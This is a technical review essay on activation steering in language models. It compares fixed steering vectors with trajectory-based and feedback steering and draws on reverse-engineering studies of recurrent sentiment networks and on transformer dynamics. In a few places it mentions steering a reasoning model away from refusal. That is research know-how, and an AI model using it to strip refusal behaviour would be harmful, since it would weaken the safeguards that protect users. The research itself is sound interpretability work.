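# Steering reasoning trajectories and steering fixed directions in language model activations

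## Steering vectors, trajectories and the question at issue

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. A researcher adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations at a chosen point. Depending on the vector, the model's answers become more cheerful or more truthful, or the model becomes more likely to refuse a request. Usually the same vector is added for every prompt and throughout the answer. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether a fixed vector can control a process with that many steps.

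### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, computing each from the text so far. The model represents each token position as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as reading the current vector, performing its computations and adding the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

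An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the experiments below, has 32 layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports that each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model generates before its answer. Because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input, steering it partway through the reasoning can affect the answer in two ways. Steering changes activations that later computation uses, and it may also change the words the model generates, which remain in the text after steering stops.

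### The steering equation

Steering replaces an activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength and the sign of the push. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, uses the name constant steering for the case in which v and α stay the same at every step of generation. The term here is fixed steering.

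The most common way to compute v is the difference in means, which is the average activation on one set of examples minus the average on a contrasting set. As a two-dimensional example, suppose that three prompts a model refuses give the activations (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), with mean (4, 2), and that three prompts it answers give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), with mean (1, 1). Then v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). If a new prompt has the activation h = (2, 4), steering with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 4.5), which is closer to refusal, and steering with α = −1 gives (−1, 3), which is closer to compliance.

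For another prompt, h = (5, 0). At α = 0.5, steering moves it to (6.5, 0.5). This is the same displacement as before, (1.5, 0.5), even though (5, 0) was already beyond the average refusal along v. The equation has no term that adjusts the displacement according to where h starts.

Averaging cancels whatever varies from example to example, such as topic and wording, but any other systematic differences between the two sets also end up in v. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, guard against this by using pairs of examples that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. They average the differences within pairs to get v. *ChainSearch* (2026) computes a similar difference for reasoning by subtracting the mean activation on incorrect reasoning from the mean on correct reasoning.

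The method took its present form in 2023, but Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, trace it to earlier work. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to perturb a model's activations, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by gradient descent, optimising each one separately. Much of the work of 2023 instead computed vectors by subtracting one set of activations from another. In June Li and colleagues shifted the output of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on other tokens) from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, and repeated the shift at every token. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness of a model named Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%. In August Turner and colleagues made a vector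 from a single pair of prompts, subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". In October Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out a broader programme for reading and altering a model's internal representations, including that of honesty. In December Panickssery and colleagues, in a paper often cited as Rimsky and colleagues (2024), averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

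Zou and colleagues already saw it as a weakness that such vectors push in the same direction regardless of the input. They instead ran the same input under two opposed prompts and used the difference between the resulting activations as v, so that v depends on the input. This method was much stronger but required extra computation for every input. They also warned that changing an early layer also changes later layers and can weaken vectors computed for those layers beforehand.

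### Three meanings of "trajectory"

The natural alternative to adding a constant steering vector is to take the trajectory of the computation into account, but the word "trajectory" has different meanings across many recent papers. These meanings are easier to compare with the activations laid out on a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. A 200-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B fills 32 rows and 200 columns, for a total of 6,400 activations.

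The layer trajectory is the path of the activations from the first layer to the last while the model computes one token. Each layer adds an update to what it receives, h(next layer) = h + f(h), which resembles one small step of a moving object. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes the layers this way. Fernando and Guitchounts treat layers as moments in time, though they acknowledge that transformers lack the inherent time dynamics of recurrent networks. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, also use "trajectory" in this sense, and when planning they ignore the later tokens the model will write.

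The generation trajectory runs along a row, with the layer staying the same while the model writes. This sense of "trajectory" is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by a course of reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) told models to begin each step of a mathematical solution with a marker such as "Step 2:". They recorded the activation just before each marker and once more just before the final answer, so a five-step solution yields six points.

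A path can also lie within a single cell of the grid. As the researcher varies the strength or target of the steering, the steered activation traces a line or curve, which Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) call a steering path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked a model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and moved its activation from the average for one weekday to the average for another through 50 intermediate points. Probability jumped between non-adjacent days when the activation followed a straight line, but moved through the days in order when it followed a curve fitted to the model's activations.

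In *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a stronger push also moves the activation further along a learned curve, and the ordinary equation h' = h + αv is a special case. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) derives the same relation for models that generate images, where steering reduces to adding a fixed vector if the curve is straight.

Some papers mix these senses of "trajectory". In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) join the updates from every layer of every token into one long sequence, going through all the layers for one token before moving to the next. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier methods for oversimplifying the dynamics of token-by-token generation, but their own theory describes how activations change across layers.

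A curved steering path shows that the right displacement depends on where the activation lies, but not that steering has to follow the reasoning from step to step. A researcher could apply a curved displacement once and not intervene again.

### Open loop and closed loop

Control engineers call an intervention open loop if it is set in advance, and closed loop if it is computed from the system's current state. A heater on a timer is open loop, and one on a thermostat is closed loop. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes most activation steering as open loop because the coefficients stay constant throughout the task.

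Steering with a constant push is always open loop, but a push that changes over time can be open loop too. Xie reduces the strength as the model writes, with α(t) = α / (1 + ωt)^k at step t. For ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength falls to an eighth of its initial value after one step and to a twenty-seventh after two. This is still open loop because the schedule is the same whatever the model writes.

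Skifstad and colleagues use feedback control. At each layer, they measure how strongly the activation expresses a feature and push in proportion to the difference between that measurement and a target value. In the earlier example, we can score each activation by its dot product with v = (3, 1), which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The refusal mean (4, 2) scores 14, the activation (2, 4) scores 10 and the activation (5, 0) scores 15. Adding v once raises any score by 10, so bringing both activations to 14 requires α = 0.4 for (2, 4) and α = −0.1 for (5, 0), a small push in the opposite direction. The full method also multiplies the push by a matrix derived from the model's Jacobians, which describe how a small change at one layer changes the next, to account for how later layers will alter the push.

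The label "closed loop" is disputed. Nguyen and colleagues use it for their design, which borrows the proportional, integral and derivative terms of an industrial controller. Skifstad and colleagues reply that the control signals are calculated offline, which makes the method in effect open loop. The formulas support this objection, because the "error" that drives the controller is an average difference between two training sets, calculated before any user's prompt arrives.

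Feedback loops can also run over different steps, such as layers or sentences. The controller of Skifstad and colleagues adjusts steering from layer to layer within one token. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) describes DynaSteer, which does so from sentence to sentence. It computes the average uncertainty of the model's token choices in each candidate sentence. If that average exceeds a threshold, it discards the sentence and has the model write it again under steering. The vectors are computed before the run, and the model's state determines only when they act and how strongly.

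### Three claims about control

One reason to doubt fixed vectors comes from recurrent networks, where researchers found that the effect of a push depends on the state it meets and on how the network carries it forward, in some cases along a line attractor, a line of nearly stable states that stores a quantity. For a model that reasons in text, that observation could support any of three claims:

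- The mediation claim: steering works largely by changing the reasoning that the model generates after the push.
- The conditioning claim: steering is more reliable when its timing or strength depends on the model's state.
- The path claim: control requires following and correcting the trajectory throughout the reasoning.

The mediation claim, that the push works through the reasoning, does not imply the path claim, that one must control the reasoning all the way along. In an invented example, a researcher takes 100 requests that a model refuses and adds one fixed vector at every token. The model writes different reasoning, and in 95 cases the answer follows from that reasoning and complies. When the researcher puts the original reasoning back and steers only the answer, the model refuses all 100 requests again. The mediation claim is therefore true of this model. But the researcher steered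 it without checking its state or correcting its reasoning along the way, and better timing could gain at most five cases. The effect lasted through to the answer because the model continued from what it had already written.

The path claim and the conditioning claim are more closely related, because the path claim implies the conditioning claim. If control requires correction throughout the trajectory, then a push that depends on the model's state must work better than one that ignores it. The conditioning claim does not imply the path claim, because a single push at the right moment might be enough.

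Mediation can be tested directly by separating a steering vector's effect through the reasoning text from its other effects on the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered a reasoning model away from refusal and either kept its original reasoning, removed it or let the model write new reasoning. The vector worked best by far when the model could write new reasoning. Such a result supports mediation, as does an effect that survives when reasoning written under steering is inserted into an unsteered run. An equally large effect with the original reasoning kept would count against mediation. Results with the reasoning removed are harder to interpret, since a reasoning model without its reasoning is in an unusual situation and may be easier to steer for other reasons.

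*ChainSearch* offers an indirect test of whether steering improves answers in mathematics and similar tasks by changing how a model reasons. If it does, a vector optimised only for correctness should reproduce both the better answers and the changed behaviour.

The mediation claim can't hold for all steering, and it is an open question only for models that reason before they answer. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction and modification by developers. Adding the steering vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The model answered with a single letter, so there was no reasoning text to mediate the effect.

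Testing whether it helps to condition steering on the model's state requires careful comparisons. A method that steers only at uncertain moments also steers less, and less steering may do less damage to the text whatever the timing. Suppose the trigger fires at 20 steps out of 100. A fair test would compare it with the same push at 20 random steps, a weaker push at all 100, and a decaying schedule like Xie's. If the triggered version holds up across more prompts than all of these, the state supplied useful information. If random timing does as well, the benefit came from steering less. The direction of the push can also depend on the state. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) uses separate vectors for separate phases of a solution, and the matching control would apply the same vectors in the wrong phases.

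Sun and colleagues come closest to acting on the path claim. They derive an ideal trajectory from correct solutions, track the model as it reasons, and steer it when it strays beyond a set tolerance. Better accuracy than an unsteered model would show that this tracking is useful, but the path claim is that it is necessary. The claim would be supported if the effect of a single well-timed push faded, the model drifted back to its old course within a few steps, and only repeated correction towards a reference path prevented this. An early push whose effect lasts until the answer would count against the claim, as would extra corrections that change many answers without improving them. One fixed vector that reliably controls a behaviour refutes the claim for that behaviour, however well a path-following method performs on the same task.

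## How a recurrent sentiment network was reverse engineered

The idea that a push depends on the state it meets comes from work on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its hidden state h. With each new token x it applies the same update rule:

h(next) = F(h, x)

Everything the network retains from the text so far must be in its hidden state h, so changing h can affect the final output only through the updates that follow.

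Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained recurrent networks to label reviews as positive or negative and then worked out how the networks did it. They used a plain ("vanilla") network and three gated designs, the LSTM, the GRU and the Update Gate RNN, whose gates control how much of the old state is kept at each update. The training data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

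On Yelp, the gated networks classified 95.05% to 95.84% of the test reviews correctly. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, reached 93.37%, and on IMDB it beat all four networks. Most of the task can therefore be done by adding up word weights. How the networks did it was much less clear, because the activity of their individual units looked impossible to interpret.

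### The search for fixed points

The method comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012). Close to a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, a nonlinear network's behaviour is nearly linear and much easier to analyse. Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points by minimising a quantity q that measures how fast the state is moving. This finds both stable fixed points and saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few. Running the network until it comes to rest finds only the stable ones.

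The researchers tested the search on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. Input pulses could set each bit to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states that the network visited during the task, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and corresponded to the eight possible memories, and most of the others were saddles between them. When the researchers increased the size of a pulse in small steps, the state passed closer to a saddle each time, until a pulse was large enough to move it to the next memory and flip a bit. Smaller pulses had no lasting effect.

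For the sentiment networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues minimised

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units and the 0 stands for no input. They accepted any state with q below 10⁻⁸. A two-unit state whose second entry moves by 0.0001 in one update has q = 0.5 × 10⁻⁸, so it would just qualify. They call these states approximate fixed points because most of them still move a little.

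The search found about 500 such points for each architecture, and they lay along a nearly straight curve. The networks' states also stayed near this curve. Two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variation in the LSTM's states over 1,000 test reviews, far fewer than before training. With no input, the state nearly stopped changing within a few steps of a random start.

This arrangement is a line attractor. Nearby states return to the line but hardly move along it, so position on the line can store a running total. "Amazing" moved the state towards one end, "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words left it roughly where it was. The line was also nearly parallel to the readout weights, which turn the final state into a prediction. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) found in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* that networks that have to track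 two quantities can form a surface instead of a line.

### How long a push lasts

Near a fixed point h*, let Δh be the distance of the state from h*. The update rule is then approximately

Δh(t) = J Δh(t−1) + K x(t)

J is the recurrent Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in unit i of the next state per small change in unit j of the current state. K is the input Jacobian, the corresponding matrix for changes in the incoming word. A word read k steps before the end of the review contributes JᵏKx to the final state, and in this approximation the contributions of all the words add up.

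Multiplying repeatedly by J is easiest to follow along its eigenvectors, the directions that J stretches or shrinks without turning. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue λ, the factor by which J multiplies a disturbance along it at each token. The disturbance halves with each token if λ = 0.5 and persists if λ = 1. The time constant τ = |1/ln|λ|| is the number of tokens a decaying disturbance takes to fall to about 37% of its initial size.

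In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest pattern of decay, or mode, had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. At those rates, 84% of a push along the slowest mode remains at the end of an average review, compared with 17% along each of the next two. All the other modes decay faster, so most of a push in an arbitrary direction fades long before the network classifies the review.

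### Right and left eigenvectors

Each mode has two vectors. The right eigenvector r is the direction in which the mode's contents lie. The left eigenvector l determines how much of a push enters the mode, and the amount is the dot product l · p for a push p. With the vectors scaled so that l · r = 1, the mode's share of the push after k steps is

λᵏ (l · p) r

If J is symmetric, l and r point the same way, but training does not guarantee symmetry. The same group's companion paper, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), notes that the right eigenvectors need not be perpendicular to one another.

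A two-unit network can show the difference. Let J have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Each step adds half of the second entry to the first, then halves the second.

| Push | After 1 step | After 2 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71) | (1.06, 0.35) | (1.24, 0.18) | (1.41, 0) |

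The lasting shift lies along (1, 0), the right eigenvector for λ = 1. The left eigenvector is (1, 1), so the size of the shift is the sum of the push's two entries. The push (0, 1) therefore leaves a shift of 1 even though it is perpendicular to (1, 0), and (1, −1) leaves no lasting shift even though it has a component along (1, 0). The push (1/√2, 1/√2) has length 1 and leaves a shift of √2.

Suppose a researcher computes a difference in means from this network, using settled states recorded after positive and after negative reviews. Those states all lie on the line, so the difference points along (1, 0). A unit push in that direction produces a lasting shift of 1, and a unit push along (1, 1) produces a shift 41% larger. If the top right entry of J is 5 instead of 0.5, the left eigenvector becomes (1, 10) and a unit push along it produces a lasting shift of about 10, while a unit push along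 (1, 0) still produces a shift of 1.

The difference in means still works here because l · r = 1, which means the network keeps a push along the line in full, though this is not the most effective push of its size. The difference in means is less reliable when the states are recorded before they have settled. For example, two sets of states that differ by (1, −1) are easy to tell apart when recorded, but a push along that difference has no lasting effect.

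Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, in their trained networks, the right eigenvector of the slowest mode lay along the line of fixed points. At fixed points all along the line, the dot product of the left eigenvector with Kx was large for positive words, large with the opposite sign for negative words, and near zero for neutral words.

### The same push in two contexts

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues had already found a case in which the left eigenvector changes. They trained monkeys to judge either the motion or the colour of a cloud of dots, depending on a cue, and trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task. The network had one line attractor for the motion context and another for the colour context.

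The researchers then gave the network brief pulses of motion input. At first, a pulse moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. After the pulse ended, the network's own dynamics increased that movement when motion was relevant and reversed it when colour was relevant. The left eigenvector, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, had turned perpendicular to the irrelevant input.

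The two-unit network can reproduce this if it keeps the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) in one context and uses (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5) in the other. The line is (1, 0) in both, but the left eigenvector is (1, 1) in the first and (1, −1) in the second. The push (1, 1) starts with a component of 1 along the line in both contexts, but it ends as (2, 0) in the first and decays to zero in the second. Measuring how well the push lines up with the stored quantity would not reveal this difference.

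Pushing activity along a direction from which an output can be read is also unreliable in some networks. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained networks with either small or large output weights. On a task that required a rotating signal, the two directions with the most activity reconstructed the output almost perfectly when the weights were small (R² = 0.99) but captured almost none of it when the weights were large (R² = 0.005), because the output then came from directions that carried little of the activity. The networks with large weights also developed a negative feedback loop that suppressed noise along the output directions and made the networks more robust to pushes along them.

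### A push repeated at every step

Fixed steering corresponds to adding the same p at every update. After T steps, a mode with eigenvalue λ has accumulated

(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵀ⁻¹) (l · p) r

For λ = 1 the sum is T, so the shift grows with every push. For λ between 0 and 1 the sum levels off at 1/(1 − λ). In the first two-unit network, adding (1, 0) at each of 100 steps moves the state to (100, 0), but adding (1, −1) never moves it beyond (2, −2). Adding (0, 1) shifts both modes, and the state reaches about (8, 2) after 10 steps and (98, 2) after 100.

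Given the Yelp LSTM's time constants, 175 identical pushes would add up to about 161 single pushes in the slowest mode and about 83 in a mode with a time constant of 100 tokens. The strength of a fixed vector is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text. In a persistent mode, a strength that suits a short review may be far too large for a long one, and the shift remains after steering stops. The length hardly matters in a fast-decaying mode, where the effect disappears soon after the last push.

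A perfect line attractor would be a good target for open-loop steering. If the Jacobian J is the same all along the line, a single push produces the same lasting shift wherever the state is and whenever the push arrives, so conditioning on the state would help only by showing how far the state still has to move. A perfect line attractor wouldn't support the path claim either, because errors off the line correct themselves and an error along the line needs only one correction. The case for conditioning rests on Jacobians that change with the state, as they did between Mante and colleagues' two contexts.

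### How "not" changes the next word

Adding up the sentiment of individual words doesn't work for phrases like "not good". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of Yelp reviews, and their best network, a GRU, lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy and fell close to the bag-of-words model. The line attractor could not account for those 4 points.

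They first built an artificial language with words worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. In this language, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. A network trained on it again formed a line attractor, but the two modifiers pushed the state off the line. While the state was off the line, "good" moved the total by −1 after "not" and by +2 after "extremely", instead of the usual +1. The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and four after "not", matching how long each modifier applied.

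To find modifiers in real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian K, and so the network's response to the next word. Words with large effects included "not", "never", "very", "definitely" and, less obviously, "zero" and "two", which matter before "stars". After "not" or "extremely" deflected the state from the line, it returned over 5 to 10 tokens. A plane captured 96.2% of the variance in the deflections, which decayed with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other.

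The researchers then removed the state's component in these directions at every step. The network still added up positive and negative words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely", and its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing randomly chosen directions had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the network needs the directions off the line for context and little else.

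They also fitted a formula for how the input Jacobian depends on the state:

K(h) ≈ K(h*) + Σₚ [(h − h*) · mₚ] Aₚ

Each mₚ is a direction off the line and each Aₚ is a fixed matrix. Three such terms captured 98% of the variation in K across the modifier words. Adding matching terms to a bag-of-words model, along with terms for the beginning and end of the review, raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%. The GRU's accuracy was 95.84%.

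The formula implies that a push along mₚ would multiply the effect of whatever word comes next. In the artificial language, a push that imitates "not" would lower the total by 2 if "good" followed, raise it by 2 if "bad" followed and do nothing before a neutral word. A researcher who averaged over many texts might conclude that the vector had no effect. This is a prediction, since the experiments removed components in these directions and did not add them.

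The GRU also gave more weight to the first and last words of a review. The first words counted for more because the network's starting state lay far from the line and acted like the word "extremely". The last words counted for more because an evaluative word's effect on the output was larger at first and took about 50 tokens to settle to its lasting value. Removing the first effect lowered test accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, and removing the second lowered it by only 0.05.

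All three gated designs handled modifiers this way. The vanilla network did not, and its response to "awful" barely changed when "not" came before it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that the vanilla network was too hard to train, since its design could in principle implement the same mechanism.

### Where the linear picture breaks down

These accounts depend on approximating a nonlinear network with a linear one near a fixed point. The approximation was decent for a single step, where Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an error of about 10% in the next state. Over many steps the errors accumulated until the two trajectories diverged, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the task is nearly linear. The eigenvectors explain what the network does with a word, but they poorly predict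 where a push will have moved the state by the end of a review.

The linear approximation can also fail when a push is large, or when a small push grows. If the eigenvectors are not perpendicular, a state can move away from a stable fixed point before it returns, and *From synaptic interactions to collective dynamics in random neuronal networks models* (2018) points out that this can carry it out of the region where the approximation holds. For example, if the matrix has rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5), every disturbance eventually dies out, but the push (0, 1) first grows to (5, 0.5).

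The line attractor is also an idealisation. According to *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), almost any small change to a network's equations destroys an exact continuous attractor but leaves a "ghost" of the same shape, along which the state drifts very slowly. Sussillo and Barak had seen something similar in a 100-unit network trained to output the average of its last two inputs. It had a surface of slow points but only two true fixed points, and the drift along the surface became visible when they ran the network for 1,000 seconds instead of the usual 30 or so. When they added random noise to the network's weights, the output drifted more, but the surface survived and the average squared error stayed below 0.01. A stored quantity only has to last as long as the task. With a time constant of 1,000 tokens, most of it would remain at the end of a 175-word review, but almost none would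 remain after 10,000 tokens.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, note that the theorem justifying linearisation covers only fixed points with no eigenvalue of size exactly 1, and every point on a perfect line attractor has one. They report that this has caused little trouble in practice. A more practical difficulty is that the search returns a collection of fixed points but doesn't determine which one to use for a given state.

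Smith and colleagues use a model that switches between linear systems as the state moves. Sussillo and Barak had tried a simple version, using the nearest slow point at each moment. Smith and colleagues instead train a second network, jointly with the recurrent network, to choose the point. The training penalises points that are not fixed and any gap between the linear and nonlinear trajectories. On a three-bit memory task and a version of the motion-and-colour task, the switching model simulated whole 25-step trials with less error than ordinary linearisation had when predicting single steps from the true state.

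However, the joint training can change the network under study. An ordinary GRU solved the memory task with stable points and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU used eight marginally stable points and no saddles, even when training started from the ordinary GRU's weights. On the motion-and-colour task, the solution stayed much the same. The method therefore builds a network that is easier to analyse, but its description may not fit an already trained network. Smith and colleagues also expect the method to fail where switching between linear systems describes the dynamics poorly, and they suggest using such failures to find the limits of fixed-point analysis.

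More recent work relies less on resting states. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 conference paper, computes Jacobians along the hidden state's actual path and disables parts of the network during chosen time windows. In networks modelled on the mouse visual system, this showed that one cell type contributed at specific moments, which analyses that ignored timing had missed.

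## How far the comparison carries over to transformers

The analysis of the sentiment networks relied on each network repeatedly applying one update rule to one vector, which held everything the network retained from earlier input. A transformer uses a growing store of results from earlier tokens instead of a single vector. It also takes its own output as input, and each of its layers applies a different function.

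### What becomes of fixed points

At each new token, a transformer's attention heads read stored results computed from the activations of all earlier tokens. This memory grows with the text instead of being overwritten. Strictly speaking, a transformer therefore has no fixed points, because every update adds a token and so changes the state.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, keep the state a fixed size by defining it as the activations of the most recent tokens and dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. They compare this to a delay system, whose next state depends on a window of past states. In the model they studied, a full window holds 3,096 tokens with 1,536 numbers each, or about 4.8 million numbers at one layer. The closest equivalent to a fixed point would be a text that keeps repeating one word.

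Attention also changes how long a push can last. In a recurrent network, a push made 500 tokens ago affects the current token only through 500 updates, each of which can shrink it. In a transformer, the current token can attend directly to the stored keys and values that the push changed. The effect doesn't have to fade with distance, and it can vanish at one token and return at the next, so no single time constant describes it.

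A transformer's earlier steps also affect later ones through the words it generates, and this effect is discontinuous. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) and gives "so" a probability of 0.51 and "but" 0.49. A push that lowers "so" to 0.505 changes no word, but one that lowers it to 0.495 makes the model pick "but", which can change everything after it. The Jacobian misses this because it measures only the effect of very small pushes, which don't change the chosen word. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same state can also lead to different next states.

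The activation has the same number of dimensions at every layer, but each layer applies a different map, so layer 11 may move a vector that layer 10 leaves unchanged. The computation also stops after a few dozen layers, whereas an attractor is defined by where states settle in the long run.

Eigenvalues lose much of their meaning too. Suppose one layer's Jacobian has the rows (0.5, 0) and (5, 0.5), and the next layer's has the rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5). All the eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeating either map would eventually shrink any push toward zero. But applying the first and then the second takes (1, 0) to (0.5, 5) and then to (25.25, 2.5). Following a push therefore requires multiplying the Jacobians of the actual layers instead of taking powers of one matrix.

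### Measurements across layers

In a 2025 study of Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token's activation at 64 points in the network, two per layer, for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They plotted each of the activation's 4,096 entries against its rate of change from point to point. The curves circled 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts liken the curves to unstable periodic orbits.

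The measured rotation is weak evidence of an orbit. In such a plot, a value moves right while it rises and left while it falls, so anything that repeatedly rises and falls tends to circle. A better control would be an arbitrary sequence that fluctuates equally often. A periodic orbit also has to repeat under the same map, but the layers apply different maps.

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether the model corrects disturbances. Using a single prompt, they replaced the activation at a chosen layer with points from a grid in the plane of greatest variation, and followed the path through the next 12 recording points. The path tended to return towards the original after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after replacements at layers 0 and 31.

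This suggests that the middle layers pull activations towards a typical path. But each replacement also set everything outside the plane to its average, which erased most of what was specific to the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model recovers what it was computing. The paper also warns that such large jumps may not resemble the model's response to subtler changes.

In their more informative follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and multiplied them to see how a push at the first layer affects the last. They summarised the product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that dominate the result. It was 6.7 for Llama, out of 4,096 directions, and 5.9 for Gemma. For OLMo it fell from 326 before training to about 42 after, so training produced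 most of the narrowing.

Two pushes of equal size at an early layer can have very different effects at the end, depending on how closely they align with the few directions that the network amplifies most. In the recurrent networks, the effect of a push likewise depended on its alignment with the left eigenvectors. In Llama's early layers, the directions that a layer amplifies most barely overlap with the directions of the amplified output. The overlap rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29 (1 is complete overlap). A direction that is good for reading a feature may therefore be a poor one to push along, particularly early in the network.

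About 98% of the Jacobians' eigenvalues are complex, which means that the layers rotate activations as well as stretching them. This finding is not very distinctive, because a matrix of that size filled with independent random numbers would have about 99% complex eigenvalues. The calculation also treats each passage's last token as if it stood alone, so the Jacobians describe the layer trajectory without the attention that connects it to earlier tokens.

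### Measurements across generated tokens

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) examines how activations change during generation, using more than 25,000 chains of thought from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on problems in law, science, code and mathematics. Anderson took the last-layer activation at each token and computed the cosine between each step and the next, which is 1 when the steps point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The average was between −0.40 and −0.42 in all eight combinations of model and subject. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer pull in opposite directions.

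There was no baseline, and the obvious one comes close to the same number. The step into a token is h(t) − h(t−1) and the step out of it is h(t+1) − h(t), so h(t) counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If activations at different tokens were independent and equally variable, the expected cosine would be about −0.5. If neighbouring activations have a correlation of ρ, those two tokens apart ρ², and so on, it becomes

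−(1 − ρ)/2

which is −0.4 for ρ = 0.2. Activations that mostly reflect the current word, with a little carried over from the last one, would give Anderson's result without any oscillation. Sun and colleagues, who measured once per reasoning step instead of at every token, did find distinct regions for successive steps of a mathematical solution.

Jaca and colleagues added tiny random vectors to the prompt's representation at the input of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and compared the resulting answers under greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical words at first, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly moved apart.

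Within a single pass through the layers, the response was nearly proportional to the push. In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance scaled as its initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling a small push roughly doubled its effect. Across tokens, however, the response had a threshold, so a small push can look harmless for many tokens and then change the rest of the text.

To find out what carried the disturbance forward, Jaca and colleagues limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they again did not diverge, because the perturbed prompt left the window before it had changed any token. With long windows, they diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that the disturbance travels through attention until it changes a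 token.

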